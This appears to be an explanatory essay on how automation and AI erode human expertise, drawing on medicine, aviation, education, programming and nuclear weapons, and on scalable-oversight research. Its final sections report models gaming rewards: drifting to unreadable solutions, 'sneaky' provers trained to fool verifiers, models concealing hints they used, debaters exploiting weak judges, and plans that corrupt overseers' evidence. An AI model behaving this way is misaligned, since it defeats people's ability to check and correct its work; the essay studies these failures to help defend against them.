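During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors often measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

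*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

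The study had no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. But they were no longer doing screening examinations, so their total workload may have risen much less than that count did.

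The patients may also have been different, since the researchers adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either their own skill had dropped and the AI made up for only part of the loss, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. The rate without AI also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men.

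Even if AI caused the drop, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors still did at least 648 examinations without AI in those three months, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to find polyps so quickly. Osmani wonders whether they had changed their habits. In an earlier experiment, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps. Perhaps the Polish doctors had started to wait for the marks, and kept waiting on days without AI.

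Other doctors doubted that the change was necessarily harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe it as "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as deciding which growths matter. The doctors in the study found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per hundred examinations in both periods, which fits this account. But advanced adenomas are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a change.

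Van de Sande and colleagues still want hospitals to schedule regular work without the AI so that doctors keep their unaided skills. The Polish doctors were already doing this, and they did worse on the days without the AI.

A more recent study found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the rates before and after AI were practically the same. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, even with AI.

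Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones kept switching between working with and without it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the less experienced Norwegian doctors were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden some deskilling, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

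Two other studies are mildly encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. In Japan, doctors' unaided detection rates kept improving over three years of using AI on other patients. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out a different problem. Examinations without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it, so the AI may have distracted doctors with trivial growths.

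*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. AI may make doctors less attentive when they work without it, but nobody has shown that it makes them forget how to do the job.

### Pilots without a map

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. For the 2014 paper *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers recorded how often the pilots strayed significantly from the intended speed, altitude or course.

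*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots studied could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

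This supports Bainbridge's claim about knowledge but not her claim about manual control. Research in the 1970s had found a similar pattern among pilots who took a break from flying. But the evidence on manual skills is mixed, since Haslbeck and Hoermann reported in 2016 that automation had weakened those skills. Casner's team also tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't tell how well the pilots had navigated earlier in their careers.

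AI systems that write proofs and programs mostly take over reasoning, so the mental tasks are a better guide to their effects. A mathematician who stops proving things has no equivalent of the manual skill that pilots apparently retain.

### A chatbot before the exam

Pilots and experienced doctors learned their jobs before they had much automation, but schoolchildren who use AI may not get that chance. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Four 90-minute mathematics sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version built to tutor them, and the rest with only their books and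 notes. They all then took an exam without AI.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with only books, but scored 17% worse in the exam. Bastani and colleagues say the pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutoring version included advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Pupils who used it solved 127% more practice problems than those with only books but, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, did no better in the exam.

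The tutor prevented the harm, but the pupils learned nothing more from their extra success in practice. The practice scores measured what a pupil and a chatbot could do together, and even a teacher could easily have mistaken them for progress. The trial used one school and a model that is now three years old, and newer tutors may well do better. The trial also couldn't show whether the pupils who fell behind caught up later.

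### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults who already had the basic skills. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python for at least a year. None knew Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had to write two small features with Trio, and about half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request.

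In a quiz right after the task, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Those with AI finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily have been chance, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) suggests that the engineers without AI scored higher because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which gave them more practice at what the quiz tested.

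Scores varied with how the engineers used the AI. Twelve relied on it heavily and averaged less than 40%. Four of them let it write everything, four asked a question or two but then handed over all the coding, and four kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes. Another twelve used it in other ways, with average scores of 65% or more. Seven of these asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They made many errors and fixed them without help, but were still faster than everyone except the four who let the AI write everything. Three asked for explanations along with the code. The other two had the AI write the code first, then asked it how the code worked.

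These groups are very small, and the engineers chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway. Shen and Tamkin also can't say whether the gap would have lasted longer than an afternoon. Anthropic expects AI agents that do whole programming tasks by themselves to harm learning more than the chat assistant did. It sells such agents, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

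Later results are mostly similar. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents make programmers more productive but harm their understanding. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used ChatGPT with 26 who didn't. Right after the session, 85% of the students without ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those with it. In a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But the ChatGPT users had spent about a third less time on the work, and a programmer can understand a program without remembering any line of it.

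In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), working programmers said that when they used AI, they stepped through code with a debugger less often and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often. But they reported almost no change in how much they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems by themselves. If that is accurate, they still get some of the practice that the engineers with AI missed in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The survey relies on programmers' own impressions, however, and people often misjudge how well they work with AI.

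### Checking work that nobody could have done

All of these studies concern things that people can do without AI, so they provide little direct evidence about superhuman solutions. People cannot lose the ability to produce a superhuman solution, such as a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because they never had it. But they could lose the ordinary skills they need to understand and extend one. Will Sawin saw that the unit distance proof needed only one prime because he had done a lot of number theory himself. A student who had always let AI do her exercises would probably not have noticed this, though no study has followed such students for long enough to find out.

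A university teacher gives a smaller example in Prospect's *Why artificial intelligence is no substitute for real learning* (2026). One of his students used AI to do a term's work over a weekend. The two of them spent hours trying to make sense of the impressive graphs, then looked at the raw data and discovered that the AI had produced garbage somewhere along the way. They knew enough to check the data, but less skilled students might have trusted the graphs. The teacher has heard that some master's students in computer science can't write even simple programs without AI.

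More practice would help with this, but Bainbridge also described a problem that practice can't solve. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this an "impossible task". Anyone checking a superhuman solver's work would normally face it. Even a mathematician whose skills were still sharp couldn't tell whether the Riemann Hypothesis proof was correct by reading it.

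Lean avoids this problem for proofs, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. They could lose that skill too if they let AI systems write all the definitions. Nothing like Lean is available for work that relies on people's judgement, as much alignment research does. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly there, because the checkers need to be very skilled and AI is taking over the work that would have taught them those skills.

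Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. People who check AI systems' work could similarly solve some problems themselves and look for mistakes planted in solutions. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) already uses code with planted changes to test how well programmers understand it. But as Bainbridge said of simulators, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. People can plant only the kinds of mistake they already know about, and a superhuman solver may make others.

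## How a whole profession can lose an ability

Regular practice can keep today's experts sharp, but they will all retire eventually. If nobody has learned from them by then, the profession will have to rely on what they wrote down. Experience in the American nuclear weapons programme suggests that written records preserve an ability less well than people expect.

### Knowledge that isn't in the documents

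*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people pass on by practice and apprenticeship and haven't fully written down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people who can do it couldn't explain. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so can store, copy and send to strangers.

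*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to partly reinvent them. The paper disputes the common belief that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks.

The wartime atomic bomb project showed how much the textbooks left out. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), J. Robert Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that three experienced physicists, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the job would be easy once someone had produced the plutonium. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about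 3,000, many of them working on practical problems that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

Copying the bomb was no quicker than inventing it. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Part of the delay came from having to make plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos.

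MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but the programs relied on approximations, and a prediction within 25% of a test result counted as "pretty good". Designers needed experience to know which parts of a program to trust. One tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but gave up. A new designer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

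These people had reasons to exaggerate, since some of the testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest treating it with some scepticism. They also concede that simpler weapons need less judgement, and that a new programme could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power. Five other countries had exploded nuclear devices by the time they wrote, so a lack of tacit knowledge evidently tends to delay a weapons programme rather than prevent it.

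The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so designers could no longer gain the experience their judgement had relied on. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes the remaining designers trying to train successors to look after weapons they could not test. Even a new glue in an old warhead could alarm the designers. Nick Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

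### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the production line, keeping only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the NNSA had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

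Officials saw the problem coming and made a sensible plan. They would open a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, use the pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant started about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when the money went to other weapons, and resumed only in part. Officials dropped the substitute almost at once. This was partly because they were confident they could make Fogbank again, though the agency had warned in its review of an earlier warhead against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

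In March 2007 they found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Fixing production cost $22 million, and developing the substitute after all cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble.

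TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal for the likely cause. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but it produced a purer material than the original. The warheads needed the missing impurity, so staff had to change the process to put it back.

Either the original workers never knew that the impurity mattered, or they knew but the records didn't make it clear. In either case, an apprentice who copied what they did would probably have made the right material. People can pass on more by working together than by writing things down, because they are unaware of some of what they know.

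The NNSA disputes part of this account. In a statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denies having lost the recipe but admits that retirements made the process harder to rebuild. It also says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. The Center has argued that bad planning did at least as much harm as the shortage of trained staff. GAO's timeline supports that, since the new plant and the warhead were each a year late. But the plan had to include two years of practice only because the people who wouldn't have needed it were gone.

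The agency recovered the ability, but it took about eight years from the decision to restart, even with some records, a pilot plant and early warning of the problem. A profession that discovered its loss in an emergency would not have that much time.

### How many learners a skill needs

A skill can also decline while people are still learning it, if there are too few learners. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of this in 2004. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying is imperfect, and the most common result is a skill level α below that person's. But the results vary, and β measures how widely. A few learners do much better than usual, perhaps through a lucky mistake, and the best of them may surpass the person they copied.

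Henrich assumes a particular lopsided bell curve for the results, known as a Gumbel distribution. With that curve, the best of N learners ends up on average β(ε + ln N) above the most common result, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. So the skill of the best person changes from one generation to the next by, on average,

−α + β(ε + ln N).

The average skill changes by the same amount, because everyone copies the best person. The −α term is the skill the group loses by copying badly, and the remaining terms are what it gains because somebody usually does unexpectedly well. Doubling the number of learners adds only about 0.69β to that gain.

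Skill stays level when the loss and the gain cancel out, which happens when the number of learners is

N* = exp(α/β − ε).

This threshold is about 616 people if α is 7 times β, and about 1,674 if α is 8 times β. Skills that are harder to copy have a higher α/β, so a shrinking population should lose its most difficult skills first and may keep improving the easy ones.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools in the island's older sites but not in its recent ones. Henrich concluded that the population had been too small to maintain its more complex skills.

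Other researchers dispute both the model and the history. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the environment than on population, so the Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that Henrich's result requires learners to find and copy the best person in the whole population. If people mostly learn from their parents, population size matters much less. Henrich and others have defended the model, and a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues gives it some support. People played a computer game in which they copied either a simple design or a complicated one, and larger groups were better at keeping the complicated one from deteriorating.

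Nobody has measured α or β for mathematicians or engineers, so applying the model to them is only an illustration. Suppose α is 7 times β and a profession cuts its intake from 1,000 learners to 500. An average gain of about 0.49β per generation becomes a loss of about 0.21β. AI might also raise α, if trainees saw less of how experts work, and lower β, if they all followed the same AI system's advice. But Henrich's formula leaves out some advantages that professionals have. They have textbooks and several teachers each, and they can improve a method on purpose instead of waiting for a lucky mistake.

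### Who pays for beginners?

Henrich took the number of learners as given. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the economist Enrique Ide asks how AI might reduce that number. He assumes that beginners gain tacit knowledge by doing simple tasks alongside experienced workers. If machines can do those tasks, experts produce more alone and take on fewer beginners, so the next generation has fewer experts to teach the one after it.

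Ide finds that a competitive market automates too many of these tasks. A firm that trains a beginner bears the cost now, and nobody pays it for what she will teach other people thirty years later. Output rises at first but grows more slowly afterwards, and in some cases people end up worse off overall. He roughly estimates that automating entry-level work could take between 0.05 and 0.35 percentage points off annual growth in US output per person. At the higher figure, output per person after thirty years would be about 10% lower than without the automation, before counting the initial gain. AI assistants could help people who missed out on early training, but they also give beginners less reason to train.

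In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar start from people's reasons for making an effort. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A farmer, for example, needs to know about crop diseases and about her own field. When she works out what is wrong with her field, she also learns a little that is useful to other farmers. If an AI system diagnoses the field for her, it saves her the effort, but other farmers learn nothing from her.

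In this model, if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut back their efforts readily enough, the community's general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though everyone still gets good personal advice. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, while better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

The result depends on the assumption that general knowledge comes only from human effort. This assumption looks weakest in mathematics, where AI systems now prove general theorems. But if nobody understands the proofs, it is debatable how far these theorems count as knowledge that the community can combine with its own.

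There is some evidence for each mechanism. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Experienced users cut back as much as beginners. Programmers presumably got their answers from ChatGPT instead, where other people could not read them.

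The clearest example of experts managing without beginners comes from surgery and involves no AI. A surgeon needs a trainee's hands in open surgery but can control all the instruments alone with a surgical robot. Matthew Beane, who studied American teaching hospitals, reported in 2019 that trainees in robotic surgery often just watched. A minority became good at it anyway, partly by practising in ways their hospitals didn't officially approve of. Patients may well have benefited from having the expert do everything, which is why the loss of hands-on training was easy to accept.

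Evidence about AI and hiring is more indirect. In 2025 Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied records from about 285,000 American firms. They found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced their junior staff relative to other firms, mostly by hiring fewer juniors, while their senior staff kept growing. The firms that adopted AI may have differed in other ways, and the study didn't measure what the remaining juniors learned.

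Park (2026) reports in *Automation Without Understanding* that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year. Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a cut of 30%. Park blames budget cuts, restructuring and the idea that there is no need to pay people to do mathematics if machines can do it. He doesn't try to separate these causes, though the timing suggests that money mattered most. Whatever the reason, the cuts reduce the supply of future mathematicians.

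### Abilities that nobody misses

During the war, a group of women at Los Alamos, many of them married to the scientists, did enormous amounts of arithmetic on hand-operated calculators. MacKenzie describes an assembly line in which one woman added, another multiplied and another cubed. Electronic computers took over the work, and few people could do it at that speed today. The laboratory worried a great deal about losing its designers' judgement, but losing this skill at arithmetic seems to have done it no harm.

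The designers' judgement lacked three safeguards that arithmetic has. Arithmetic is explicit knowledge, so anyone could relearn it from a school textbook. A second computer can check the first one's results, and the physicists who use those results still know what the calculations mean.

People can also recover an ability easily if they act while somebody still has it. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then resumed the lessons about ten years later for fear that an enemy could disable GPS. The method was in books, and plenty of older sailors had learned it. In mathematics, a committee led by Edward David warned in 1984 that federal funding had declined. According to Park, funding then rose substantially, though it never reached the committee's targets and the commitment faded within a decade.

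Park thinks mathematicians' skills are more like a surgeon's, and says nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after watching videos of it. He adds that even proof-checking software depends on those skills. When one team had an automated system translate the unit distance proof into Lean, the system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that proved nothing. Another team completed the translation only by assuming two deep theorems without proof. His point about software was fair in July but is weaker now. In November, Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which an AI system helped write, assumed nothing beyond the standard axioms.

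If Campante is right that even imperfect experts become more valuable as AI's work gets harder to judge, their scarcity may protect a profession. He considers the objection that people may not need to understand something if it works, and replies that someone still has to test whether it does, so demand would shift towards people who are good at testing.

This is a good argument about people who are already experts, but it is less clear that it applies to beginners. If experts' pay rises, more people will want to become experts, which may be enough to keep the profession going. But training a weapons designer took five to ten years, and a firm that needs an expert now will offer more money to an existing one. By Ide's reasoning, firms would still train too few beginners, because the rewards come later and go mostly to other people.

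### When the loss does harm

An ability is safe to lose if the machine that replaces it rarely fails and people can check its results without having the ability themselves. Calculators meet both conditions. But much alignment research can be checked only by people who are able to do it, so losing that ability could also mean losing the ability to check the results.

If the machine fails, the harm depends on how long people can manage without it and how long they need to relearn the work. An eight-year delay was tolerable for Fogbank because the old warheads still existed, but a hospital whose diagnostic system failed would need doctors who could make diagnoses that same day. A few practitioners who keep teaching can greatly shorten the relearning, since learners can start from a working example instead of from records. These practitioners have to do the real work themselves, because people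 who only look after the documents may not know what is missing from them.

Some abilities also support others. People can understand a physical theory without multiplying large numbers by hand, but mathematicians who stopped finding proofs might get worse at understanding and extending the machines' proofs, which they had meant to keep doing. Nobody knows how much practice at finding proofs would prevent this, and a profession that guesses too low may not notice for years. For example, the doctoral students whom George Washington University didn't admit in 2026 would mostly have finished in the early 2030s, so the profession may not notice their absence until then.

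## Training AI systems to give solutions that people can follow

How much expertise a profession needs to keep depends partly on how hard AI systems' solutions are to follow. Developers have some control over this difficulty because they choose what to reward when they train a model. Several groups have tried rewarding solutions that a person or a weaker checker can assess. This work is part of *scalable oversight*, research on how people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

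### When only the answer counts

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the simplest reward is 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the working. A model trained on a lot of human mathematics starts out with a fairly clear style, but under this reward it can drift away from that style if another gets more answers right.

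*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained on school word problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems it couldn't solve reliably, where checking mattered most.

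Forty-five seconds is very little time, and the GPT-4 family of models is now old. The experiment shows that training for correct answers can make solutions harder to follow, but not that it always does. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers does not by itself make a model's reasoning checkable. Readable working can also mislead people, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *TRACE* (2026) cites experiments in which models that had exploited a hint mentioned it less than half the time.

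### Writing for a weaker checker

Kirchner's team tried to keep solutions readable by setting up a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The prover's task is to convince the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role.

Each round starts by training the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by earlier provers. The prover then trains against this verifier. In the version that worked best, any solution that the verifier rated less convincing than average for that problem scored −1. A more convincing solution gained points if it suited the prover's role and lost points if it didn't. The sneaky solutions are added to the next round's training data, so the next verifier learns to spot mistakes that the previous one missed.

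The ideal outcome has two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no sneaky prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the prover can be any function, a certain type of stable outcome of the game has both properties. Real models aren't that flexible, and training may not reach a stable outcome, so the theorem explains the game's design but doesn't guarantee that training will produce these properties.

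Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only on correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to notice, although that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed.

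The method worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was as big as the prover, the solutions were good but hard to read. If people are as far behind a future solver as the smallest verifier was behind the prover, the method may fail for them too.

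The contractors also only had to judge whether a solution was right, so the experiment tested whether they could verify solutions, not whether they understood them. The training needed problems with known answers, which don't exist for problems that no person can solve. For proofs, Lean could check correctness without an answer key.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a successor to this work, tries to avoid the loss of accuracy. One model solves the problem by any method, and a separate *translator* turns its solution into a form that a verifier can check. The solver never changes, so it loses no accuracy. The researchers report that the solutions became "qualitatively" more legible, but leave tests with people to future work. They also suspect that part of the original loss arose because the prover had to write its solution without reasoning first.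 A translation has to be faithful as well as clear, or people could face the same problem as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where the paper and the code contained different arguments.

### Two debaters and a judge

A judge may also learn more from two systems that disagree. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Each system earns a reward for winning, so it has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

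The idea of debate comes from complexity theory. In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust, instead of just checking a fixed proof. A debate adds a second prover who wants the first to fail. Suppose one debater says that White can force a win from some chess position within forty moves. A full proof could be enormous, but if both debaters play perfectly, they can settle the claim with one game. The judge only has to know the rules and see whether White wins in time.

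Irving and his co-authors proved that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly decide any question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists think it is much larger.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work for a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The code's author traces through the function step by step, and the critic disputes only a step that relies on a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can quickly look up the version without understanding the program. So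 with debate, as with Lean, people can learn that a solution is right and still know little about why.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters aren't perfect, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Imagine a debate in the 1880s in which one debater claims that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor below its square root, which is about 12.1 billion. She divides the numbers below the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent knows from Lucas's method that the number is not prime, so one of her ten claims must be false, but he doesn't know which, and he may challenge only one. If he picks the wrong range, everything she says afterwards is true and he loses. If he picks the right one, she splits it into ten smaller ranges and he has to guess again.

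She doesn't know where the factor is either. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both sides know is flawed although neither can find the flaw. A modern computer would soon find Cole's factor, but the same trick works with a product of two enormous primes. Such arguments came up naturally in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form people could judge. For the program, that would mean documenting how every piece works. The documentation might be very useful to anyone who wanted to understand the program, but requiring it gives up most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

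Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second debater's task. The first debater, the *prover*, still breaks the claim into parts. The second, the *estimator*, now only states how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a part whose estimate it disputes, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that part down further. The prover earns points when the estimates for the smaller parts are inconsistent with the estimate for the larger claim, provided it named the direction of the error correctly. At the last step, human judgement replaces the estimator's estimates.

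In the example, the estimator says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and gives each range a 10% chance. This fits his view that the number isn't prime. To beat him, the prover would have to name a range where 10% is too high or too low. She can't do that without knowing something about where the factor is, so she gains almost nothing over many such debates.

The researchers prove that some estimator can counter any dishonest prover with not much more computing power than she uses. An honest prover can win too, but that guarantee depends on a number ρ (rho), which measures how fragile her argument is. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument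 that fails if any one of its ten parts fails has ρ = 10.

The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of times the argument must be broken down. With d = 3, that is 1/256 for the argument about the drug and 1/10,000 for the argument with ten essential parts. The fragile argument may be correct, but its reward could easily be too small to distinguish from the noise of training. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to be safe. This seems sensible for evidence about drugs, but many mathematical proofs are also fragile, because they fail if one step is wrong. (The protocol's main theorem had a mistake in an earlier version, which three of the authors found and repaired.) *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol and identifies the need for stable arguments as the limitation of this one.

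Experiments with debate have had mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text that they had too little time to read. Debate did help when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, compared with hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The paper mainly found that debate helped people correct their judgments but didn't do the same for weaker AI models. This is inconvenient for developers, who mostly use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Debaters have also learned to exploit a weak judge's habits. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate reduced this exploitation compared with a standard method, but it leaves to future work the tasks whose answers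 can't be scored automatically, where people need debate most.

### Rewarding only plans that people can judge in advance

A long plan can be harder to judge than a single answer, because early steps may corrupt the evidence that people later use to judge the result. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to remove the incentive for plans that do this with a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025, *MONA*).

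Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each step so as to maximise

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

With MONA, the system instead maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, bases approval on a prediction of how useful the step will be, without waiting to see what happens. A system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. It gains nothing from an early step that sets up a later reward without the overseer's knowledge.

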